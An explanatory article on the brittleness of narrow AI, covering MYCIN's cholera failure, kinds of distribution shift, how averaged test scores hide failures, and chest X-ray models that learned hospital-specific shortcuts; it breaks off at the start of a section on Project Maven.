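# Brittleness of narrow AI: failures on novel situations, moral choice and judgement

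## What brittleness means, and how recognising patterns differs from judgement

Narrow AI is software for one kind of task, such as finding vehicles in drone video, reading chest X-rays or playing Go. Some narrow AI systems outperform professionals at the same task. Their characteristic weakness is brittleness, a sharp drop in performance when conditions differ from those they were designed or trained for. A brittle system can do excellent work for months and then fail badly on a case that looks to a person much like the rest.

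In *The Surprising Brittleness of AI* (2020), Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, calls an algorithm brittle if it stops working once the few assumptions behind it no longer hold. She gives the example of speech software that understands a speaker from New York City but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. This kind of failure is a nuisance on a telephone menu but can be fatal in a car. Her driving examples are just as ordinary, such as snow over part of a lane marking or a branch in front of a traffic sign, though a human driver hardly notices the branch.

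Every system has limits, and brittleness depends on how performance changes near them. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) defines robustness, the opposite quality, as a graceful decline in performance for inputs at the edge of the design domain or slightly beyond it. Its example of a method that lacks robustness is Q-learning, in which a program stores a value for each situation met in training, as in a lookup table. A new situation has no stored value, however closely it resembles one met in training.

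Systems also often give no sign of this loss. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) treats this as the real danger, because people and machines are both sometimes wrong, but a machine usually doesn't show when it is outside the conditions in which it is competent. A system's stated confidence could serve as the warning if it falls when accuracy falls. The agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration.

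### MYCIN and the cholera patient

AI researchers described programs as brittle before today's machine learning existed. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge as rules that programmers wrote by hand. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called these programs brittle. He meant that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not detect their own limitations.

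McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked for the patient's name, age and sex, then for suspected organisms, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results, and the physician typed single words or stock phrases in reply. The program had a collection of rules, each with a pattern and an action. It compared the patterns with the facts entered so far and carried out the action when one matched, until it arrived at a course of antibiotics. McCarthy reported that MYCIN, used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and level with experts in bacterial disease who had to answer in the same format.

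For a patient with the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills through loss of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the treatment ended.

The reason is that MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not illness or death. Strictly speaking, it didn't represent patients either, since it never compared one with another. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy added that MYCIN made no prognosis. It computed its recommendation from the answers typed in, without working out what would happen to the patient while the drug took effect. The physicians who supplied the rules had thought about such effects for the cases they had in mind.

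McCarthy also gives an example of a failure that was harmless because the physician could see it. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and a physician who typed in the name of a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". The cholera bacterium, however, was in MYCIN's vocabulary, so a rule matched and MYCIN gave a confident answer.

Experts disagreed even then about how much this mattered in practice. Some of those McCarthy asked would have sold MYCIN to doctors if someone kept its database current, while others thought it far from usable because it could not recognise its own limitations. In the audience discussion in *Common Sense Reasoning*, the lecture's closing part, one questioner argued that a consultation is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy answered that the physician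 was supposed to supply it, and that he did not think it clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. He said that plenty of useful programs, including chess programs, had none. So brittleness alone was no argument against using a program, although somebody who knew about cholera had to read the output.

### Fitting a classifier to examples

Programmers wrote MYCIN's rules. In a modern image classifier nobody writes them, and the limits come from the data instead.

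Take a program meant to separate photographs that contain a vehicle from photographs that don't. The developers start with n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is a photograph in the form of a long list of pixel values and y is the right label, usually supplied by a person. The classifier is a function f with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. A loss function L gives a penalty for each answer, small if f(x) agrees with y and large if it does not. Training consists in changing the parameters slightly, one small batch of examples after another, so as to lower the average penalty:

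(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The developers want to lower the risk itself, which is the expected penalty over all the cases the system could meet, but they don't have all those cases. The textbook section *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that they use the average over the training examples as a substitute, hoping the two are close.

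Developers test a finished classifier by scoring it on labelled examples they held back from training. If it gets 95% of 1,000 such examples right, its true accuracy should be within about 1.4 percentage points of that score nineteen times out of twenty, allowing for ordinary sampling error. This guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the test examples, known as the training distribution.

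The textbook gives a first-hand example of how wide the gap can be, involving a start-up that wasted a significant sum while developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had trouble getting samples from healthy older men, so it used samples from university students instead. A classifier could have separated the patients from the students almost perfectly, and a held-back test would have confirmed the result, because its samples would have come from the same two groups. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and drinking. In a clinic full of older men, some ill and some well, most of the other differences would disappear.

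The fitting procedure does not distinguish a sign of the disease from a sign of being nineteen, because using either lowers the average penalty. Researchers call a misleading feature like the second a shortcut.

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) wrote that a person looking at a photograph sees a tiger, while a trained algorithm has clusters of line segments and a label that goes with them. This is a simplification, because a deep network forms its own features during training, and edges are only the most basic of them. But the label does attach to a mathematical relationship among pixels, and that relationship can break even when the tiger is still in the picture.

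### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system is used on and those it was trained on. The frequency of each combination of input x and label y, written p(x, y), can be factored as p(x) × p(y|x) or as p(y) × p(x|y), where the bar means "given". A shift can change different factors, and the consequences differ enough to treat these cases separately.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian at night, but the model can fail to recognise one because training constrained its function only where there were examples. Its outputs for night images are whatever the fit to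 daytime images happened to produce.

If the training data include some night images but too few, developers can give each one extra weight, in proportion to how much more common such images are in use than in training. According to the textbook section, this doesn't work for a kind of input that never occurred in training, because the required weight would be infinite, so only new data will help. Cummings compared collecting such data to putting a finger in a dyke. She doubted that it could ever be a full answer, because each new sensor, and each new condition the sensor meets, requires another large round of examples.

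**Changed base rates.** In label shift, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, but the inputs associated with each label stay similar. The standard example is a disease that is common in one hospital and rare in another. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, so its overall accuracy is 90% in both hospitals. If 500 of 1,000 people are sick, it flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, so nine flags in ten are right. If only 10 of 1,000 are sick, it flags 9 correctly and 99 wrongly, so about one flag in twelve is right.

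This is the easiest of the four to correct. In the second hospital the classifier flags 108 people in 1,000. If the developers know that it flags 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, they can calculate that 1% of people there have the disease, and correct for the change without any new labels. The method assumes that the disease looks the same in both hospitals and that no new disease has arrived.

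In what researchers call concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, cite the redefinition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The older criteria used signs of inflammation and the newer ones use signs of organ dysfunction, so a patient with identical measurements may count as septic under one set but not the other. They also mention COVID-19, which had no diagnosis code until April 2020. Hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome, and a model fitted to those records would reproduce the old labels.

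Monitoring the inputs does not protect against this problem. The textbook section gives an extreme example in which everyone agrees overnight to call cats dogs and dogs cats. The photographs are unchanged but every answer is now wrong, so someone has to collect new labels.

An opponent can deliberately choose inputs that make a model fail. Cummings cited researchers who put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, after which a vision algorithm classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Other researchers changed a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel. Spammers do something similar when they rewrite a message until it passes the filter. Formally, these can count as changed inputs, and *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) groups them with corrupted and naturally different data. But it is useful in practice to treat them separately,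 because an accidental error that occurs once in a thousand cases may be tolerable, while an opponent who finds that case can present it every time.

The opponent need not be hostile. In another example from the textbook section, a lender discovers that people in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than people in sneakers, and starts lending on that basis. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, though none is more creditworthy than before.

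Real shifts rarely occur one at a time, and Butler and colleagues think that mixtures are the rule in healthcare. They describe an imaginary sepsis model that works at the hospital where it was developed but fails at another. Investigators see that the inputs differ and try reweighting, which helps little. The actual cause is that the hospitals' monitoring equipment differs and gives different numbers for the same patient, so the measurements need recalibrating. The statistics showed that something had changed, but to find out what, somebody had to know how the data were produced.

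### What an average hides

Test scores are averages, and an average can look healthy while part of what goes into it does not. Suppose a system is right on 95% of familiar cases and on 55% of unfamiliar ones, where a coin would get 50%. If 2% of the test is unfamiliar, the overall score is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 55% = 93.1% + 1.1% = 94.2%

The near-total failure on unfamiliar cases lowers the overall score by less than one percentage point. Publishing separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar cases would help less than one might expect. A test of 1,000 cases would contain only 20 unfamiliar ones, so the 55% score on those would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

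The average can also mislead a buyer about which of two systems to choose. Compare the system above with a sturdier one that is right on 93% of familiar and 85% of unfamiliar cases:

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Brittle system (95% / 55%) | Sturdier system (93% / 85%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.2% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 87.0% | 91.4% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 89.0% |

The brittle system scores higher on any test in which fewer than about 6% of the cases are unfamiliar. A developer who goes by the score on a conventional test will therefore choose the brittle system, and will be wrong if the world turns out to be more varied than the test.

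These numbers are invented, but real systems can behave this way, even though comparisons of many models have found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data too. That correlation suggests that a developer can simply pick the best scorer, but *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is often a product of averaging. In one experiment, the researchers trained nearly 3,000 models to name the animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at three locations, and tested them at a fourth. Over all the photographs from the fourth location, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and on unfamiliar pictures was 0.89. Then they searched for a subset with the opposite pattern, and found about 1,000 photographs, some 16% of the total,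 on which the correlation was −0.77, meaning that the models that did best on familiar pictures tended to do worst on these. Many of these photographs showed animals partly hidden or in infrared. The rest looked more like the training data, for example a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight.

A search like this could turn up a pattern by luck, so the researchers selected the photographs with one group of models and checked the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets chosen only for difficulty showed a weak positive one, so difficulty does not explain the reversal. The extent of the reversal varied widely between datasets. In a collection of online comments that models had to judge for toxicity, about half of the unfamiliar test set showed a clear reversal, compared with 6% in a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.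 The comforting rule therefore holds for some data and fails badly for other data, and it is impossible to tell which from the overall score.

A model's score can also change without a change of location. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It found that when performance is uneven across a benchmark's subject areas, removing some questions to restore balance can change the overall score significantly. The score therefore depends partly on how many questions of each kind the benchmark's makers happened to include.

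### From recognition to judgement

The discussion so far is about whether the system gives the right label. People who use such systems usually want more than correct labels, and the psychology of skilled work has terms to describe what else they want.

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, set out the standard account of situational awareness in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She distinguished three levels: perceiving what is relevant in one's surroundings, understanding what it means for one's goals, and anticipating what will happen next. An image classifier does only part of the first, because people have already decided which objects it should label. Cummings described a collision in which the other two were missing. A tractor-trailer was backing up very slowly in front of a driverless shuttle. The truck's driver expected the shuttle to back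 up too, as a human driver would have done, and did not know that it had no driver and could not operate in reverse. Labelling the truck more accurately would not have prevented the collision, because the shuttle lacked an understanding of what the truck's driver was trying to do and of where the trailer would be a few seconds later.

Endsley kept awareness separate from decision-making. Someone may understand a situation fully and still choose badly. Judgement is part of decision-making. It means deciding what matters in a particular case, including whether the usual rule or category applies.

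Cummings placed judgement at the top of a four-level scale that extends an older one by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Each level involves more uncertainty than the one below it, and she illustrated them with examples from driving. Keeping a car between the lane lines is a skill. Stopping at a stop sign means following a rule, which involves some uncertainty because the driver has to recognise which rule applies. A driver needs knowledge to infer the rest of the sign when leaves cover half of it. The top level is expertise, which a driver needs, for instance, at a junction where several signs contradict one another. No rule resolves the contradiction, so the driver must rely on judgement and intuition.

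She explains brittleness by contrasting how machines and people reason. Machine learning works from the bottom up, from sensor data to patterns, whereas people also reason from the top down, using expectations to fill in what they can't see. A driver who sees bits of a lane line through snow, for example, infers where the rest of it runs. This explains well why lane-keeping is easy to automate on a sunny day. Her further claim that machine learning fundamentally lacks top-down reasoning is harder to accept as it stands. She made it in 2021, before large language models came into general use, and one can test whether a given system fills in missing information. The scale is useful whatever the results of such tests.

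In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment. He used "reckoning" for calculation in the widest sense, including everything that deep learning does, and "judgment" for deliberation that responds to the actual situation and rests on ethical commitment. A reckoning system works with a description of the world whose objects and categories other people have already chosen. Someone with judgment checks the description against the world and gives it up when it doesn't fit. Smith thought this requires that the outcome matter to whoever is judging. He held that the systems of his day did not meet this condition, but he did not rule out that a machine could.

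Cummings and Smith disagree about what judgement is. If it is a way of coping with high uncertainty, as Cummings holds, then a machine that copes has judgement, and experiments can test whether it does. If Smith is right that judgement requires a stake in the outcome, a machine could respond well to every strange case and still only be reckoning. Experiments can't settle whether such a machine is judging or reckoning, but they can show whether it detects that a category doesn't fit, which is the part of Smith's idea that bears most directly on safety.

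A correct label can leave the decision open. Suppose a classifier correctly puts the chance of a tumour at 10%. If missing a tumour is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy makes sense whenever the chance exceeds about 2%, so the doctor should order one. If missing a tumour is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20% and she should not. The decision depends on how the two harms compare, which the image does not show, and a frail patient may reasonably weigh them differently from a healthy one.

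This calculation assumes that the doctor is already considering the right options. MYCIN's advice on cholera failed because the right option was missing. The program identified the correct bacterium and recommended a drug that would have killed it, but the patient most urgently needed fluids. MYCIN only recommended antibiotics, so identifying bacteria more accurately would not have helped him.

### Narrowness as a matter of degree

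The textbook definition of narrow AI, a system confined to one task or domain, does not fit large language models well, since they translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. Kriuk (2026), in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes calling a system narrow if people have to adapt it whenever its circumstances change. By that standard most language models are also narrow, since people rewrite their prompts and retrain them. This definition seems too broad, because it puts a model that handles hundreds of tasks in the same class as a tumour detector. But Kriuk is right that narrowness comes in degrees. A detector trained on drone video of one desert is narrower than one trained on video from five continents, and a general-purpose model, trained on very broad data and used for many tasks, is much less narrow than either.

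Broader training reduces the number of unfamiliar cases but cannot eliminate them, if only because the world changes after the training data are collected. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained before 2023 that, when asked which team Lionel Messi plays for, may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. As with the redefinition of sepsis, the relation between input and answer has changed, and the model's very broad training did not prevent the error. A user can correct it by supplying a recent news report. How far breadth protects against less obvious shifts, and whether it brings anything like judgement, has to be tested, and several of the cases below test general-purpose models alongside narrow ones.

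## Chest X-ray models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

In the blood-test example above, a classifier could do well by distinguishing students from older men, because every healthy sample came from a student. X-ray collections can have a milder version of the same flaw. Hospitals use different scanners and image processing, and some treat far more sick people than others. A model trained on X-rays from several hospitals can therefore predict disease partly by recognising the hospital.

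Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for this effect in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396 and a network of hospitals in Indiana 3,807. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. Part of this difference was real, since most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels also contributed, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

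The researchers trained convolutional neural networks, then the standard image classifiers, on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They held back a fifth of the patients at both NIH and Mount Sinai for testing, and used the Indiana images only as an outside test of the pneumonia models.

### Why the pooled score was so high

The study measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of ill patients a model flags against the share of healthy patients it flags, at each threshold for flagging. The area under it equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

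| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each model trained at one hospital did worse at the other. The model trained on both hospitals (bottom row) had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, although it scored no better than 0.805 at either hospital alone. This is possible because a pooled AUC also compares ill patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other.

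Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and 30% are ill at hospital A but only 2% at hospital B. A score that depends only on the hospital gives everyone at A the same high number and everyone at B the same low one. Together the hospitals have 320 ill and 1,680 healthy patients, which makes 537,600 pairs of one ill and one healthy person:

- In 300 × 980 = 294,000 pairs, the ill patient is at A and the healthy one at B, so the ranking is right.
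- In 300 × 700 + 20 × 980 = 229,600 pairs, both are at the same hospital, so they tie.
- In 20 × 700 = 14,000 pairs, the ill patient is at B and the healthy one at A, so the ranking is wrong.

AUC = (294,000 + ½ × 229,600) / 537,600 ≈ 0.76

Within either hospital, all patients get the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. A doctor at A can't use the score to work out which of her patients has pneumonia, yet its AUC on the pooled test is higher than that of the model Zech and colleagues trained and tested at the NIH.

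The effect was larger with the real data. When Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled test images only by the average pneumonia rate of the hospital each came from, they got an AUC of 0.861.

### Showing that the model used the hospital

A model can only use the hospital as a shortcut if the image reveals where it was taken. The researchers trained another network to identify the source of each X-ray, and it was wrong on just 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which looks different from one hospital to another. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

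This doesn't prove that the pneumonia model used the information. To test whether it did, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
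| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model did better on the pooled test when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease, but none of this gain carried over to Indiana. It is less certain that the shortcut made the model worse there, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The margins of error are therefore wide, and those for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

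Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. A network could tell whether a portable scan at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

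### COVID-19 and the worst possible dataset

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers who investigated these detectors, told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that a system trained on such data can recognise which dataset an X-ray came from without learning anything about the disease.

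DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind. Their first dataset combined negative images from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used with 408 positive images that others had gathered from scientific papers and websites. They tried to improve on this with a second dataset, which took both kinds of image from the Valencia region of Spain, though the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several.

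The models had AUCs of about 0.99 on new images from their own dataset, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so they had lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The Valencia models did no better than the others on the other dataset, which the researchers had not expected.

Simpler networks showed the same gap, so the networks' complexity did not seem to explain the drop. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. They made this change because "positive" might have meant different things in the two sets of images. Images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs.

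They then used three methods to find out what the models relied on. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted left-right markers, image edges and corners. Next, they trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The detectors usually classified the altered negative images as positive and the altered positive images as negative.

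The third method, editing the images by hand, gave the most direct evidence because it changed one thing at a time. In one example, the researchers swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's estimated probability that the negative patient had the disease rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Only about four of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect.

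### Why training favours the shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that failures like these have a common cause. As with the blood test, training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, so a piece of metal beside the shoulder can be as useful as a shadow on the lung. The labels mark which images show pneumonia, but not which part of each image the network should use.

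When several features predict the label, a network tends to rely on the one that is easiest to learn. A metal token has nearly the same shape in thousands of images, while pneumonia varies from patient to patient. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual training method favours simple functions, and that the usual loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. If the token already gives mostly right answers, the remaining loss is small and does little to push the network to learn the signs of pneumonia.

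Which patterns are easy to learn depends on the network's design. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A person would tell them apart by shape, but the network learned to use position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes its output largely independent of an object's position.

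Testing on held-back data from the same source can't reveal any of this. A model could sort the stars and moons by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would correctly sort new pictures made in the same way. To tell the rules apart, a tester has to break the link between the features, for example by putting a star where the moons used to be.

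The pneumonia model trained on both hospitals probably learned more about the disease than Geirhos and colleagues suggest when they cite the study as a case of good prediction "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The model still scored 0.733 and 0.805 within the individual hospitals, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Recognising the department may explain some of that, but probably not all of it. The generative networks in the COVID-19 study also changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, so the images contained real signs of disease that a model could learn. These models seem to have used both signs of disease and shortcuts, which makes them harder to catch than a model that has learned nothing about the disease.

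### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, so the same procedure gives a different network each time. If several rules fit the data equally well, chance can determine which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this underspecification, because the training data and the test score do not determine how the model will behave elsewhere.

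In a small demonstration from *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained networks to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 apart from 5 to 9, using images with a coloured pixel in one corner that always matched the answer. The networks differed only in their random seed. Some came to depend on the pixel and did much worse on images without it, but in one batch 84 networks never developed a lasting gap of more than five percentage points.

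In the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Alex DeGrave said that researchers usually publish instructions for building a model rather than the trained model, and that one set of instructions can produce a range of models. Someone who rebuilds a medical model from its published description to check it may therefore end up testing a different model. To account for this, DeGrave's team trained and examined hundreds. A hospital faces the same difficulty when a supplier retrains a product. The new version may match the old one on the usual test but behave differently on the hospital's own patients, so the hospital can't rely on the earlier outside test.

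### When a shortcut leads to failure

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) uses a model simple enough to solve exactly to distinguish three claims that people often conflate: that the data contain a shortcut, that the model has adopted it, and that the model will fail because of it.

Half the patients are ill, and the classifier receives two yes-or-no features. One is a sign of the disease that is right with probability (1 + γ)/2 at every hospital. The other is a shortcut that is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ varies between hospitals. The shortcut is always right if ρ is 1, right half the time if ρ is 0, and wrong more often than right if ρ is negative.

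A usable shortcut exists if ρ is above zero in the training data. Training then gives it some weight even if the sign of disease is perfect. Let w be the weight on the sign of disease. As the weight on the shortcut rises from zero, the average penalty changes at the rate

−ρ × 1/(1 + eʷ)

which is negative whenever ρ is positive, so using the shortcut a little always lowers the penalty. But if the sign of disease is perfect, and training includes the common extra penalty on large weights, the sign keeps the greater weight and the classifier makes no errors at any hospital.

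The classifier adopts the shortcut only if the shortcut was more reliable in training than the sign of disease, meaning that ρ was greater than γ. It then follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. Whether it fails depends on the new hospital. In Li's numerical example, γ is 0.55 and ρ in training is 0.80, so the sign of disease is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. At a new hospital where ρ is 0.70, the classifier is right 85% of the time and is still more accurate than one that relies on the sign of disease. Where ρ is −0.30, it is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance.

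Real networks have many more features and blend them, so these thresholds don't apply to them directly, but the distinction helps in reading the X-ray studies. Recognising the hospital from an image showed that a shortcut existed, while the altered pneumonia rates and the swapped markers showed that the models had adopted one. The evidence of failure is strong for COVID-19 and weaker for pneumonia in Indiana. Li's example also shows that a model can adopt a shortcut and still pass an outside test if the shortcut holds there.

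### More varied data and tests at outside hospitals

The pneumonia study gives some support to the obvious remedy of training on more hospitals. The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, against 0.756 and 0.725 for the models trained on one, though with 39 cases the difference could be luck. But adding a second hospital also gave the model a new shortcut, which made its pooled score very misleading. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the pooled score and the Indiana score were almost equal, so balance between the hospitals matters as well as their number. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every institution in a study should supply both positive and negative cases.

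Careful data collection also seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that test whether a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates positive from negative cases. They found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. These programs can find only the shortcuts their developers thought to look for. More detailed labels are another option. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) reports that finer annotations on the X-rays, instead of one label per image, reduced shortcut learning and improved results on outside data.

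Developers can also remove known shortcuts, for instance by editing the markers out of the training images. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows how this can make the model less accurate for some patients. Suppose the real sign of disease has a weight of 1, scanner contrast 1.5 and the marker 1, and each weight is added if the cue points to the right answer and subtracted if it misleads. For a patient for whom only the contrast is misleading, the total is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the model is right. Without the marker, the total is −0.5 and the model is wrong. In Alavi's simplified model, accuracy in the worst-affected group never falls as developers remove more shortcuts, but accuracy in other groups can.

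Testing at an outside hospital would have exposed the flaws in the COVID-19 detectors, and no developer should skip it, but it can miss shortcuts that exist at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that detects the tube will score well on past images from any hospital, then miss a new emergency patient who has no tube yet. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so even the remaining scores of 0.70 to 0.76 may depend partly on shortcuts.

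An outside test also needs enough ill patients to detect a drop in performance. In the pneumonia study, performance fell significantly in three of five comparisons between inside and outside tests. The other two were both in Indiana, where only a large drop would have been detectable. Testers can also report the score for each hospital separately, which requires no new data. In the pneumonia study, this would have replaced the combined score of 0.931 with scores of 0.805 and 0.733. To detect shortcuts that hold everywhere, testers have to edit the images or choose patients in whom the shortcut and the disease do not occur together, such as those with a collapsed lung and no tube.

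### Medical imaging since the pandemic

A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason. That paper presents free software that checks X-ray collections for problems before anyone trains a model on them. More encouragingly, *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a detector that its developers evaluated on four clinical datasets with 15,097 patients.

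The best evidence that narrow systems can work reliably in practice comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden with more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. According to results published in 2025, screening with the software found about 29% more cancers than standard screening, and radiologists did about 44% fewer readings. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports using the software as an aid in a programme like Sweden's. A clinic with different machines or patients would still need to test it.

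General-purpose models are trained far more broadly than the X-ray classifiers, but they can also take shortcuts on medical tests. Geirhos and colleagues had recommended checking whether a system can succeed without the information it supposedly needs. Gu and colleagues did this with leading general-purpose models in their 2025 paper *The Illusion of Readiness*. The models often still answered questions about medical images correctly after the researchers removed the images, and trivial changes to the prompt could flip their answers. Some of this guessing may be sensible, since a patient's age and symptoms make certain diagnoses more likely. But a question that a model can answer without the X-ray does not measure how well it reads X-rays. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study, but a higher score on the same questions would not show that they read the images better.

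## Military image recognition taken to new terrain

The X-ray models lost accuracy when they were used at a different hospital. Military recognition models may face much larger changes at short notice, since the next war could be in a different climate and against an enemy with different equipment. The best-documented example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to find objects in drone video because American drones recorded far more footage than analysts could watch.

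Much of the public information about how well Maven's models perform comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an excerpt from her book *Project Maven*, calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool" whose limits the American military is still discovering. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, suggests that her sources may have sometimes given her a curated view of the project. Most of the accuracy figures she reports are poor, so a bias in the project's favor doesn't seem to be the main problem. A bigger problem is that the figures are usually single percentages, which can mean several things for a detector.

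### First detections in Somalia

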